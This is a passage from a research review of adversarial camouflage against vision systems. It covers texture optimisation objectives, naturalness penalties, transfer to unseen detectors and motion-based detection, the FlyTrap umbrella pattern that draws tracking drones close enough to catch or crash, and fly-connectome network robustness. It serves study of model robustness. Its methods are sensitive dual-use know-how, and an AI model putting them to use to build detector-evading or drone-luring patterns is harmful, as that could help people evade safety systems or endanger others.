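Most of these methods work in a similar way. A program wraps a texture around a 3D model of a car or a person, renders it from a random viewpoint in random light, places it in a scene and runs a detector on the image. It then calculates how to change the texture to lower the detector's score, and repeats. Li, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach*, give one of the clearest statements of the objective. In simplified form, the program looks for the texture T that minimises

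average of D(T, v) over all v + a·S(T) + b·P(T) + c·N(T),

where v is a combination of viewpoint, distance and lighting, and the weights a, b and c determine how much each penalty counts.

D is the detection score, in which Li and colleagues combine the detector's confidence with the overlap between its boxes and the real object. A texture gets a low score, as intended, if the detector reports nothing or draws its box in the wrong place. As with the turtle, averaging favours textures that work from many positions. A texture that scores 0.1 from the front and 0.9 from the side averages 0.5, so the program would choose one that scores 0.4 from both.

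S measures roughness, meaning how much neighbouring pixels differ. Rough textures look like noise to people and print badly. P measures how far each colour is from the nearest printable colour. Without this penalty, the program might use colours that a screen can show but a printer can't reproduce.

N measures how unnatural the texture looks, and studies differ most in how they define N. "Natural" can mean hard to see against the background. Li and colleagues, for example, penalise colours that differ from the background's average. It can also mean unsuspicious, like the stop-sign stickers that passed for graffiti. *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (Xie, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of cars covered in anime characters, which attract attention but which people accept as decoration.

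Giving naturalness more weight usually costs attack strength. Suppose that a program has found three textures that are equally smooth and printable, with these made-up scores:

| Texture | Detection score D | Unnaturalness N | Total if c = 0.1 | Total if c = 0.5 | Total if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud | 0.10 | 0.90 | **0.19** | 0.55 | 1.90 |
| Muted | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 | **0.50** | 1.10 |
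| Close to background | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.75 | **0.90** |

The program chooses the lowest total, shown in bold. As c rises from 0.1 to 2, its choice moves from the loud texture to the one close to the background, and the detection score rises from 0.10 to 0.70.

Sun and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they gave more weight to matching the background. Each further increase in the weight lowered attack success more and improved the match less than the one before.

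### Early attempts at a natural look

Huang and colleagues wanted people to take their patterns for ordinary prints on clothes or paintwork, so they kept each pattern close to a natural image. Volunteers wore the patterns and walked towards a camera while changing posture. The detector recognised them as people in about 23% of 3,693 video frames. In 120 photographs of two real cars with patterns on them, it gave the right label 24% of the time. The researchers did not ask people whether the patterns looked natural.

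Sun and colleagues objected that people could still easily notice such designs, so they began with the background. They measured naturalness by how much the person's pixels differed from the scene's, not by asking people. They concluded that optimising against the detector did not harm naturalness, but in the forest the difference rose from 169 with background matching alone to 299 with the attack added. In the desert, it more than quadrupled, from 118 to 525. Both results were still well below those for ordinary clothes, which were 729 in the forest and 1,377 in the desert.

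### UYE and the toy truck

Xie and colleagues presented a method called UYE at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. UYE first computes a texture that matches city scenes from a driving simulator. It then uses DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on unlabelled images, to produce a map highlighting the objects in an image, and changes the texture until the map highlights the background instead of the vehicle.

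This process uses no detector, so all four detectors in the tests were unseen. That brings UYE closer than most methods to the model-independent design that Xi and colleagues called for in 2021. The table gives each detector's average precision on simulated images. This measure ranges from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Detector | Unaltered vehicle | Background match only | UYE |
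|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.479 | 0.247 | 0.137 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.556 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Co-DETR | 0.596 | 0.540 | 0.277 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.606 | 0.341 | 0.120 |

Volunteers also rated how natural the patterns looked. UYE averaged 6.0, compared with 6.1 for Sun and colleagues' 2022 method and 5.8 for Huang and colleagues' 2019 method. Four patterns designed mainly to fool detectors scored between 2.4 and 4.8. Although the 2022 method scored slightly higher than UYE for naturalness, it was less effective against all four detectors.

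The program needed far more ratings than volunteers could provide, so Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, score 5,000 images. They then trained a smaller network to predict those scores and used its predictions as a naturalness penalty. To check GPT-4o's scoring, they compared its average scores for seven methods with those of 20 volunteers. The correlation was 0.60 with no special instructions and 0.93 when they gave GPT-4o examples and asked it to reason in steps.

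The comparison rests on only seven averages, and GPT-4o gave the least natural patterns higher scores than the volunteers did. One pattern scored 3.6 from GPT-4o and 1.6 from the volunteers. GPT-4o's score for the finished UYE pattern is also not independent, because the program had optimised the pattern for a network that imitates GPT-4o. GPT-4o rated the pattern as more natural than the unaltered vehicle, at 5.9 against 5.2.

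Xie and colleagues also varied the weights of the naturalness penalties. With neither penalty, YOLOv8's average precision fell to 0.124, but GPT-4o scored the pattern's naturalness at only 3.8. Adding the penalty based on GPT-4o's scores raised these figures to 0.280 and 6.3. Doubling its weight raised them to 0.380 and 6.4, which weakened the attack considerably and made the pattern look barely more natural.

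The two goals don't always conflict. When the program also had to keep the texture close to the original background match, adding the GPT-4o penalty improved both results. YOLOv8's average precision fell from 0.317 to 0.218, and the naturalness score rose from 4.6 to 5.9.

The physical trial was much less successful. The researchers put printed patterns on a toy truck and photographed it on asphalt. YOLOv8 scored 0.739 on the plain truck and 0.838 on the truck with the UYE pattern, so the camouflage made the truck easier to detect. Grounding DINO's score fell, but only from 0.922 to 0.802. UYE still came first in the paper's overall ranking, because half of that ranking depended on GPT-4o's naturalness score.

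### Splinter patterns and army colours

Two studies from June 2026 use patterns modelled on military camouflage instead of matching a scene. The cell patterns in *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* resemble splinter camouflage, which is made of angular patches. The study compared each optimised pattern with random ones that had the same colours and number of cells. This is a good control because both kinds look like splinter camouflage, but only the optimised patterns contain information from a detector.

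When computer-generated people wore random patterns, the detector YOLOv10 had an average precision of 0.59 to 0.70, depending on the colours. Optimised patterns reduced this to between 0.26 and 0.29. The attack was much weaker when a patch was placed on people in ordinary photographs instead of covering their clothes, reducing average precision only from 0.45 to between 0.39 and 0.42.

The researchers also kept the optimised shapes but swapped their colours for those of another palette, and the patterns then worked no better than random ones. Changing the lightness of a single colour could raise the network's average precision by about 0.17. A printed version would therefore need accurate colours, and fading or unusual light might weaken it.

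*VFACamou* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) designs clothing to hide people from detectors on drones. One of its naturalness penalties keeps the colours close to a military set that includes jungle green, desert yellow and urban grey. Another keeps the contrast within small areas near a chosen level, because military patterns tend to have moderate contrast and irregular shapes of several sizes.

In digital tests, Faster R-CNN missed the person 93% of the time when the researchers optimised the pattern against it, but only 59% when they left out training at a range of apparent sizes. YOLOv8 missed the person only 67% of the time when they optimised patterns against it, and an earlier method called UV-Attack did better than these patterns on five of the eight detectors tested.

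For the physical trial, a drone filmed a person wearing the printed pattern in different postures and at different distances. Yan and colleagues ran five detectors on the video and concluded that the pattern remained effective. But they do not describe a comparable flight over someone in ordinary clothes. Detectors can miss small or oddly posed people anyway, so without that comparison it is hard to tell how much the pattern contributed.

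Neither study tested whether people noticed the patterns. Yan and colleagues report only that the naturalness penalties raised a measure of colour similarity from 64% to 75%. The Voronoi study concludes that people could not tell its optimised patterns from ordinary ones of the same type, but leaves tests with people to future work. Even if the conclusion is right, a pattern that resembles an army uniform isn't necessarily hard to see, and it might attract attention in a city street.

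### How biological the methods are

Background matching is the biological principle with the best support here. Sun and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both tested scene-matching textures before adding any attack, and in simulation these textures alone made detection harder. In the toy-truck trial, though, the background texture raised YOLOv8's score from 0.739 to 0.898, so the benefit may not carry over easily to real objects.

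None of these studies tests disruptive coloration. In the experiment with artificial moths, markings that ran over the edge of the wings protected the moths best. A comparable test would place the same markings either across the outline of a vehicle or garment or inside it, and compare how often detectors found each version. The contrast penalty in VFACamou treats a patch in the middle of the chest the same as one that crosses the body's outline at the shoulder.

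The Voronoi study offers some evidence that disruption doesn't explain its results. Its random patterns had bold, angular patches too, yet detectors found people wearing them far more easily than people wearing the optimised patterns. The optimised shapes also lost their effect in new colours, but they should have kept some of it if they worked mainly by breaking up outlines. The shapes and colours together seem to exploit a weakness in the network.

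Some naturalness penalties may even discourage disruption. *SeamCam* (2026), which measures camouflage by how well an observer can locate the animal, notes that measures based on similarity to the background can wrongly count strong internal contrast as poor camouflage. A penalty on any colour that differs from the background's average would have the same problem, since disruptive markings often need such colours. *SeamCam* gives only three animals as examples, but the reasoning doesn't depend on their number.

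Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, make the most explicit comparison with animals. They use an image generator to restyle vehicles in photographs. One strategy, which they compare to a chameleon's, copies the vehicle's immediate surroundings. The other copies something common in that type of scene, such as trees for a car park, so the vehicle wouldn't need new colours every time it moved. They compare this to grasshoppers that resemble dry leaves.

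The grasshopper strategy differs from masquerade, in which a leaf-like insect also has the shape of a leaf. Fang and colleagues' program deliberately preserves the vehicle's structure, so it produces a car with the colours and texture of a tree, which people would be unlikely to mistake for a tree.

Their test with people doesn't address this either. Participants chose which of three methods best matched the area the program was copying. They chose the new method in 53% of cases for the chameleon strategy and 85% for the grasshopper strategy. This is good evidence that the new method matched the area more closely than its two rivals did, but it doesn't show that people overlooked the vehicle or took it for something else.

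### Unseen detectors and commercial cars

The table shows how well detectors performed with the pattern in place, including detectors the designers had not targeted. The figures for Li and colleagues and for Fang and colleagues are average precision multiplied by 100. The others are the percentage of cases in which the detector found or recognised the person.

| Study | Designed against | Same detector, no pattern | Same detector, with pattern | Unseen detectors, with pattern |
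|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, walking people | Faster R-CNN | 95 | 4 | 8–85 |
| Sun and colleagues, people in forest | YOLOv3 | 100 | 24 | 11–51 |
| Li and colleagues, cars | YOLOv5 | 98 | 9 | 5–51 |
| Fang and colleagues, vehicles in everyday photographs | Faster R-CNN | 86 | 16 | 30–40 |
| Yan and colleagues, people | Faster R-CNN | Not given | 7 | 4–60 |

The spread in the last column is a bigger problem for an attacker than the average. Some unseen detectors did worse than the one the designers had targeted, while others still found the object at least half the time. The 2019 pattern was almost perfect against the version of Faster R-CNN it was optimised for, but another version with a different internal network still recognised 78% of the people. All these tests used digital images, and most scored each image separately, so they don't show whether a tracker would lose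 the object.

*PhyCamo* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes poor transfer to overfitting. During optimisation, a pattern comes to rely partly on peculiarities of one network that others don't share. Transfer between related networks is therefore easier. The Voronoi patterns, for instance, lowered average precision by a mean of about 0.37 across YOLO versions 9 to 12, but these all belong to one family. The fall ranged from 0.18 for the most resistant model to 0.51 for the least.

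Some apparent transfer also occurs simply because the texture is unfamiliar. When Li and colleagues covered a car in random noise, the average precision of a detector called RT-DETR fell from 0.798 to 0.426. Their optimised pattern reduced it to 0.053. Almost half of the total drop could therefore come from putting any strange texture on a car, which supports the sceptics' view that unfamiliar images are much of the problem.

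Transfer seems to be better in some other tasks. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) studied patterns that interfere with face recognition. Patterns designed without constraints harmed unseen models about as much as the model used to create them.

Outdoor conditions make the patterns even less effective. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found that fog and rain weakened vehicle camouflage by obscuring the details that mislead the detector. Distance makes the vehicle harder to detect, but it also weakens the camouflage by blurring the pattern.

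None of the studies in the table tested a camouflaged vehicle or garment on a commercial system. The best evidence is still the road-sign test on four car models by Wang and colleagues, in which nearly every attack failed. The results suggest that success against research models poorly predicts success against real cars. The method with the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, failed against all four cars. The two methods that succeeded had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, and each worked with only one of the two research models the team used to design the patterns.

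Full (white-box) access to the network might not have solved the problem. Wang and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier attacks to account for systems that store the signs they detect. Some white-box attacks that had succeeded roughly 50% to 90% of the time by the usual measures then succeeded at most 6.6% of the time.

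## Whether movement hides an object from a machine or reveals it

Most of the patterns in the previous section were tested on detectors one image at a time. A camera on a car or drone films continuously, so it captures a moving object in a series of different images. Movement exposes most animal disguises, but whether it exposes an object to a machine depends on how the software uses successive frames. Some programs ignore the order of the frames, some use it to follow an object they have already found, and some search for movement itself.

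### Three ways of using time

A detector that reads single frames, as most versions of YOLO do, returns the same boxes for each frame regardless of the order of the frames. An object therefore can't hide from it by swaying like a leaf or by approaching along a path that makes it look stationary. Movement doesn't reveal the object either. A moth walking across bark is as hard to find in each frame as a resting one, as long as it still matches the bark beneath it. Movement matters only if it changes how the object looks in a single frame, by blurring it or showing it from an unusual angle. The most relevant animal trick is flicker-fusion camouflage.

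A tracker links a detector's boxes into a path, so it depends on what the detector finds. The tracker itself can also misjudge movement, which makes motion dazzle the relevant form of camouflage. A pattern that pulled the box slightly forwards or backwards would make the estimated speed wrong, as Jia and colleagues' attack did within two or three frames. If a tracker needs six frames of steady detection to start a track, it might never follow an object that the detector finds only now and then. Once an object has a track, briefly evading the detector does little to hide it.

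A system that computes optical flow can look for regions that move differently from the background. Matching the background's colours gives an object little protection, because its texture still shifts against the background. Motion masquerade could matter more here than anywhere else, since an object swaying among swaying leaves is only one of many moving patches. The same sway would be the only movement in view against a bare wall. *Seeing as Humans Do* (2026) describes a program that learns to separate objects by watching how things move, and includes leaves among the moving parts that the program picks out. The program would probably pick out a swaying mantis too, but something else would have to distinguish it from the leaves.

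### Stripes and exposure time

Stripes blur for an animal when they pass faster than its eyes can resolve. A camera's equivalent limit is its exposure time, the fraction of a second during which it collects light for one frame.

Suppose one dark and one light stripe together take up 2 degrees of the camera's view, and the stripes move at 100 degrees a second. In an exposure of 1/50 of a second they shift by 2 degrees, so each point in the image receives light from a whole dark stripe and a whole light one, and the pattern averages out to grey. In 1/1000 of a second the stripes shift by only 0.1 degree and stay sharp.

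If the stripes shade smoothly from dark to light, the share of their contrast that survives is

|sin(πx) / (πx)|,

where x is the number of cycles that pass during the exposure.

| Exposure (s) | Shift (degrees) | Cycles, x | Contrast left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 99.6% |
| 1/200 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 90% |
| 1/100 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 64% |
| 1/50 | 2.0 | 1 | 0% |
| 1/30 | 3.3 | 1.67 | 17% |

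A moving object's stripes are more likely to blur into grey at dusk, when cameras tend to use long exposures, than in sunshine, when they tend to use short ones. Even then, the grey has to match the background. A camera that turns to follow the object will also keep the stripes sharper, as a predator's moving eyes can.

Stripe width is another obstacle to hiding a vehicle with motion blur. A vehicle crossing the view at 10 metres a second travels 20 cm during a 1/50-second exposure, but only 1 cm during the 1/1000-second exposure a camera might use in bright light. Stripes narrow enough to blur completely in the shorter exposure might be too narrow for a distant camera to resolve even on a parked vehicle.

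Sharp stripes can cause a different error in a flow-based system. At 30 frames a second, the stripes in this example move 3.3 degrees between frames, or one and two-thirds cycles. All the stripes look alike, so a program that matches each stripe to the nearest one in the next frame would pick one a third of a cycle behind it and report slow backward movement. Wheels appear to turn backwards in films for the same reason. The front and rear of the object don't repeat, though, so they could still reveal the true direction.

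### A second camera

Motion camouflage works for one viewpoint, and we can use the earlier example to see how much a second viewpoint reveals. After two seconds, the observer is at (10, 2) and the mover is at (4, 0.8), directly between the observer and the bush at (0, 0).

A stationary camera added at (10, −5) would see the mover cross the scene. Its line of sight to the bush makes an angle of arctan(5/10), or 26.6 degrees, with the horizontal axis, and its line to the mover makes an angle of arctan(5.8/6), or 44.0 degrees. The mover therefore appears about 17 degrees away from the bush. The gap was 6 degrees a second earlier and will be 33 degrees a second later.

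Even if the second camera were only 1.5 metres from the observer, at (10, 0.5), it would see a gap of about 6 degrees. Two cameras on the same vehicle could be enough to expose the approach.

Even a single moving camera records two clues to the mover's presence. The first is looming, as the mover's image grows by almost half between the second and third seconds. The second is parallax, in which nearby objects shift across the view faster than distant ones when the camera moves. The mover is 6.1 metres away but shifts like the bush, which is 10.2 metres away, and a program that estimates depth could detect the mismatch.

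### Finding camouflaged animals on video

In *Betrayed by Motion*, Lamdouar, Yang and colleagues (2020) reported the first large test of whether movement exposes animals to a machine. They built a program to find camouflaged animals from movement alone and tested it on 141 video clips of 67 kinds of animal, a collection they named Moving Camouflaged Animals (MoCA).

The program first computes the optical flow between two frames. Because the camera has usually moved too, the program aligns the two backgrounds and subtracts one frame from the other. This leaves mainly the outline of whatever moved independently. A memory carries information across the clip so that the program can keep track of an animal that pauses.

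Lamdouar and colleagues scored the program by overlap, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes as a percentage of the total area they cover. The full program averaged 39.4. Without the alignment step it scored 27.6, and with alignment but no memory it scored 25.5. Raw optical flow is evidently a poor guide to where an animal is. The lower score without memory also suggests that freezing after a short movement protects an animal less from a system with memory.

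Later studies added motion to programs that also use appearance. *CamoSAM2* (2025) tested a network with and without a component that compares five successive frames. The test used MoCA-Mask, a set of MoCA clips with exact outlines of the animals instead of boxes. *CAMotion* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 programs on MoCA-Mask and on a new collection of 474 videos covering 151 species. The table shows the average overlap in each study. The first three rows compare programs that use only appearance with one that uses only motion, and the other rows compare appearance alone with both.

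| Test | Without motion | With motion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary videos (2020) | 80.3 | 65.3 |
| MoCA, animals that travel (2020) | 35.9 | 47.8 |
| MoCA, animals that only change pose (2020) | 35.1 | 20.7 |
| MoCA-Mask, one network (2025) | 25.8 | 33.0 |
| MoCA-Mask, best of each kind (2026) | 35.7 | 42.2 |
| CAMotion, best of each kind (2026) | 55.1 | 52.3 |

Movement revealed the animals that travelled, but not those that only moved a leg or turned their head. In the 2020 study, combining motion with appearance raised the score for these pose changes to 38.0 and slightly lowered the score for travelling animals, to 45.0. The 2025 row is the clearest evidence that motion helps, because it compares two versions of the same network.

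The last row is more surprising, because HGINet, a program for still images, outperformed every video program on most measures even though about 93% of the animals in that collection move or change shape. The comparison isn't quite fair, since HGINet worked on larger images than ZoomNeXt, the video program that came closest to it. Yao and colleagues also found that HGINet was better at separating an animal from a confusing background but could lose it in the next frame. ZoomNeXt followed animals more steadily but carried its mistakes into later frames. Optical flow was little help when the camera changed position or the animal hardly moved.

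Finding the animal seems to be harder than following it. SAM2, a general video model, normally follows an object that a user has pointed out. When Yao and colleagues removed that hint, SAM2's overlap on the new collection fell to 0.3. Even with hints, SAM2 does much worse on camouflaged animals than on other video tasks, according to *CamSAM2* (2025). *CamoSAM2* produces the hints automatically. Its motion-aware network locates the animal, and SAM2 traces it. This raised the overlap on MoCA-Mask from 33.0 to 54.2, a larger gain than motion alone had given.

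### The best results and their false alarms

*GMOS* (2026) reports the highest success rate on the original MoCA clips, 83.7%, up from 67.5% for the previous best method, SegAnyMo. GMOS processes five frames spread over half a second with a network trained to reconstruct scenes in three dimensions, and does not use optical flow. The network provides depth information that can separate real movement from parallax. The training videos include 1,715 clips of people holding still while the camera moves around them. They also include clips from MoCA-Mask, so some of the improvement may come from training on similar footage.

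Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the published programs in *Moving Regions, Not Moving Objects* and scored how well they traced the animals' areas and outlines. GMOS's lead over SegAnyMo nearly disappeared, with scores of 64.0 and 62.5 on MoCA. GeoMotion, another recent method, scored only 25.4 on MoCA but 84.1 on a set of ordinary videos. Methods designed to find moving objects can evidently still depend heavily on the objects being easy to see.

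False alarms matter too, because a system that reports movement everywhere doesn't reveal much. Jin and colleagues put together a set of videos in which only the camera moved and counted the frames where each program marked more than 20 pixels as moving. SegAnyMo did so in 93% of frames, GMOS in 20%, and their own program, MoRSe, in 0.75%. MoRSe compares two frames and marks only the part that moved, so if a person lifts an arm, it marks just the arm.

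MoRSe can miss very small movements, but comparing frames further apart could still expose a slow stalker. An object that creeps a fifth of a pixel per frame moves 6 pixels in a second at 30 frames a second. When Jin and colleagues let MoRSe compare each frame with eight others instead of two, the share of moving areas it found rose from 80.4% to 83.3%, but the share of its marked areas that were really moving fell from 86.7% to 84.8%.

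### Blur and unusual views

Movement can still protect an object by making it harder to recognize in individual frames. Unusual angles were enough to fool the classifiers in Alcorn and colleagues' tests, and may have helped hide the flapping robots.

The newer evidence on motion blur is less encouraging for anyone who wants to hide. Yao and colleagues labelled their videos with eight kinds of difficulty and examined four leading programs. The programs did worst with small animals, unclear edges, partly hidden animals and groups. They did comparatively well on clips with motion blur, though they still struggled with fast-moving animals and those leaving the frame. This doesn't mean that blur makes an animal easier to find, since the blurred animals may have been larger or closer. The extra information in the movement can't explain the whole result either, because two of the four programs used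 only still images.

A moving object also gives a detector more chances to recognise it. Suppose a detector recognises a turning object in 20% of frames. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one success in a second of film, or 30 frames, would be 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so those 30 frames might be equivalent to only five independent ones, which would lower the chance to 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. One success may be enough for a system that raises an alarm, but not for a tracker that must recognise the object in six frames in a row.

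Darkness helps a moving object stay hidden. *Seeing as Humans Do* names night scenes as a practical weakness because optical flow becomes unreliable in low light. The longer exposures used at night also add blur and make stripes more likely to merge. These tricks therefore probably work best against an ordinary camera at night.

### FlyTrap and the shrinking box

Linking frames can also help an attacker, because an error in one frame can affect what the machine does next. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) studied drones that follow a person at a set distance. The drone's tracker starts with a picture of the person and draws a box around the best match in each new frame. Many such drones estimate distance from the size of this box. If the box shrinks, the drone flies closer until the box returns to its original size.

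The person points an umbrella printed with an attack pattern at the drone. The pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella. If the box is half as tall as it should be, a drone that started 10 metres away will come to about 5 metres. The pattern has to work at each new distance to keep the drone coming, so the researchers optimised it over a simulated approach. They could also make the false boxes keep the proportions of a person and shrink gradually, as if the person were walking away.

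A hunting cuttlefish's moving stripes seem to mask the growth of its image as it approaches a crab. FlyTrap also interferes with size as a sign of distance, but it does so by making the person appear to move away. The attack does not depend on the person's own movement, since they can stand still throughout.

On recorded video, the pattern succeeded 53.6% of the time on average, across four trackers and a range of thresholds. An umbrella printed with a photograph of the tracked person succeeded 36.0% of the time. With people and places that were not in the training videos, the pattern's success rate fell to 34.0% and the photograph's to 12.6%.

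The full method succeeded in 100% of the physical tests, but an operator carried the drone instead of flying it. The operator walked towards the umbrella from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres until the box regained its original size. Success at the loosest threshold, 9 metres, means little because some trials began closer than that. At the more informative half-metre threshold, the strictest, patterns optimised for a gradual approach succeeded in every trial against the two trackers they were tested on, while patterns without that feature never succeeded against any of the four trackers.

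Checking successive frames for consistency was not a reliable defence. One check, which monitors the shape and movement of the tracker's boxes, flagged 60.7% of basic attacks but only 2.8% of those designed to stay consistent. Another, which compares the tracker's box with a separate detector's output and an estimate of the person's pose, flagged 52.4% of the consistent attacks. However, an ordinary umbrella set it off 66.3% of the time, so its alarms would be hard to act on.

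The patterns worked poorly against trackers they were not designed for. Those optimised for a gradual approach averaged only 4.0% against such trackers, compared with 13.1% for the simpler version. One of the simpler patterns contained a shape like a standing person, which Xie, Fakih and colleagues think may explain the difference. If so, a pattern that resembles something every tracker has learned to follow transfers better than one tuned to a single network, which is an argument for the kind of imitation animals use.

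The team also tested the attack on three commercial drones without access to their software. They report that it drew the drones in, and in some demonstrations brought them close enough to catch or crash. This result is more serious than those from the road-sign tests on commercial cars.

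## Whether animal eyes and artificial networks fail for the same reasons

An animal's disguise will fool a machine only if it disrupts something that both the machine and the animal's observers depend on. A perfect background match always does this, since no observer could tell the object from its surroundings. But most natural disguises leave plenty of information in the image and exploit how a particular observer uses it. They help a designer only if the network relies on the same cue as the bird, crab or bee they evolved to mislead.

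To find out whether two observers rely on the same cue, researchers have to examine how each one works. That is rarely possible with an animal, but the fruit fly is a partial exception.

### A fly's visual system in a computer

In 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built an artificial network from the fruit fly's connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. Later papers call the network FlyNet or flyvis. The connectome fixed its 45,669 simulated neurons and about 1.5 million connections, and training adjusted only 734 parameters, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds. After the network learned to estimate optical flow in an animated film, many of its neurons responded like those of real flies, although the training used no recordings from flies.

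Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, tested FlyNet on a collision task in which a simulated ball or cube flew towards the viewer and either hit or missed. A small second network, trained on 6,000 such approaches, estimated the probability of a hit from the activity of FlyNet's motion-detecting cells. The researchers then searched for surface textures that lowered this probability when the object was on course to hit. Each texture stayed fixed to the object throughout the approach, like paint.

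### An illusion that reverses motion

People, macaques and flies are all susceptible to an illusion called reverse-phi. If a moving pattern swaps light and dark from one frame to the next, it appears to move backwards, and a fly that sees it turns the wrong way.

A calculation that Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed in 1956, after studying a weevil, predicts this effect. It compares the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. Garcia-Duran and colleagues adapted it to approaching objects, whose images expand outwards:

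g(τ) = average of [Cᵢ(t − τ) × Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) × Cᵢ(t)]

Here Cᵢ is the brightness at the inner of two neighbouring points and Cⱼ is the brightness at the outer one, both measured relative to the average of the whole image. The time is t, and τ is a short delay. The average in the formula covers all times and all neighbouring pairs. A positive result indicates outward motion, and a negative result indicates inward motion.

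Suppose a bright patch moves between two points. The point it covers is 2 units brighter than average, and the other is 1 unit darker than average.

| What happens | Inner, before | Outer, before | Inner, after | Outer, after | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch moves outwards | 2 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| Patch moves outwards, light and dark swap | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −4 + 1 = −3 |
| Patch moves inwards | −1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 − 4 = −3 |

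The illusion and real inward motion give the same result, so a detector that used only this calculation could not tell them apart.

FlyNet was also susceptible. When the researchers repeatedly inverted the object's contrast, the estimated probability of a hit dropped sharply at each inversion and recovered in between. Estimates of the object's position and velocity became inaccurate at the same moments.

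### A fixed texture with the same effect

The textures optimised to mislead FlyNet also inverted the correlation, giving values of g close to those of reverse-phi. Although these textures are fixed and do not flicker, repetition may explain the inversion, since regular stripes that move too far during the delay can seem to move backwards, like wheels in films.

To test whether inverting the correlation was enough to cause the error, the researchers searched for textures that minimised g at a delay of 80 milliseconds. The estimated probability of a hit fell to about 0.3. When they maximised g instead, it stayed above 0.8. The search didn't need the network's internals or outputs, so this is the best evidence so far that knowledge of an animal's visual system could guide an attack on a model.

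Unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to explain why a misleading texture fools the network. The researchers started from a misleading texture and searched for the nearest one that made the network classify the object correctly. The texture they found was just as far from the training textures as the misleading one. The network's estimates of position and velocity also recovered, although the search had not aimed to correct them. However, the test measured unfamiliarity only by differences between pixels, and two textures that are equally distant by that measure may not be equally unfamiliar to a network.

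The evidence that the misleading texture and the reverse-phi illusion affect the same cells in the same way is weaker. Across 5,768 motion-detecting cells, activity under the misleading texture correlated with activity under reverse-phi at 0.874. The correlation was 0.864 for the restored texture and 0.834 for the original. These differences are statistically reliable but small.

The moving stripes of a hunting cuttlefish may exploit a similar calculation, because the model of crab vision that Santon and colleagues used also compared neighbouring points. But neither study tested whether such a pattern would mislead the optical flow software in a car or drone.

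### What the fly's wiring contributes

Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested only one version of the fly network. It was a hybrid of two trained copies, because no single copy had the right responses for all eight types of motion cell. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) tested all 50 published copies and compared them with ordinary convolutional networks (which scan an image with small filters) trained on the same task.

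Reverse-phi worked on both the fly networks and the convolutional networks, but only under some conditions. Between 1 and 46 of the 50 fly networks output backward motion, depending on the speed and width of the stripes. In one condition, 37 of them did, as did all ten of the small and medium convolutional networks. A network therefore doesn't need a fly's wiring to have this weakness, which is encouraging for transferring tricks from animals to machines.

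However, a simpler explanation for why such different systems fail together is that the misleading information is in the image itself, as it is with a perfect background match. Any system that measures motion might respond to it. Swapping light and dark in a regular striped pattern produces the same picture as shifting the stripes by half a repeat. Dhawan used a more complicated pattern to avoid an exact match, but it still contained some backward motion.

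Most of the fly networks did not reproduce a second illusion. Flies turn when they view a stationary pattern in which brightness repeatedly rises gradually and then drops. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 fly networks would respond as flies do to both this pattern and its mirror image. Three did so for the original pattern, three others for the mirror image, and none for both. No convolutional network responded to either. A model can evidently copy a fly's wiring and still lack one of its weaknesses, so an attack that works on one may not work on the other.

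Both studies found that the wiring gives no general protection against attack. Garcia-Duran and colleagues measured robustness as average accuracy over a range of attack strengths, with a maximum score of 1. Against one white-box attack, FlyNet scored 0.38, while a network with the same number of connections but without the fly's detailed wiring scored 0.62. RAFT, a widely used optical flow network, scored 0.77 but needed almost 150,000 times as much computation as FlyNet.

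Dhawan measured how large a change to moving stripes would reverse the direction a network detected. At most contrasts, the fly networks required a change of 21% to 27% of the stripes' contrast. A convolutional network with the same number of parameters usually required only about 13%, but larger ones required 15% to 25%, so the fly networks' advantage mostly disappeared. The most effective changes seemed to work by adding motion in the opposite direction, which fits Garcia-Duran and colleagues' explanation for their textures.

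Using more frames helped networks cope with ordinary disturbances. FlyNet and two related networks, which all continuously combine new input with earlier activity, coped well with noise, flicker and camera shake. Garcia-Duran and colleagues also retrained a convolutional network to use five or ten frames instead of two, and it became more robust to all six common disturbances they tested. With noise on the object's surface, for example, its score rose from 0.93 with two frames to 0.99 with ten. A disguise that depends on a few bad frames would probably work less well against such a system.

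The researchers note that FlyNet leaves out the cells that detect looming in a real fly and trigger its escape, and that it does not model learning or the chemical signals that adjust how neurons respond. They also note that they tested only one trained example of each design, on one simple task. In Dhawan's results, switching off the output of the motion cells left 40 of the 50 fly networks with little or no ability to report direction, while two still passed the test. Networks with identical wiring had learned to solve the task in different ways, so an explanation that holds for the one hybrid tested may not hold for others of the same design.

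### Texture, shape and colour

The best-known difference between people and image classifiers is how they use texture. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues reported that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were biased towards texture. A strongly biased network would tend to label a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant", whereas most people would call it a cat. Such a network might be easy to fool by changing an object's surface but hard to fool with masquerade, which also depends on shape.

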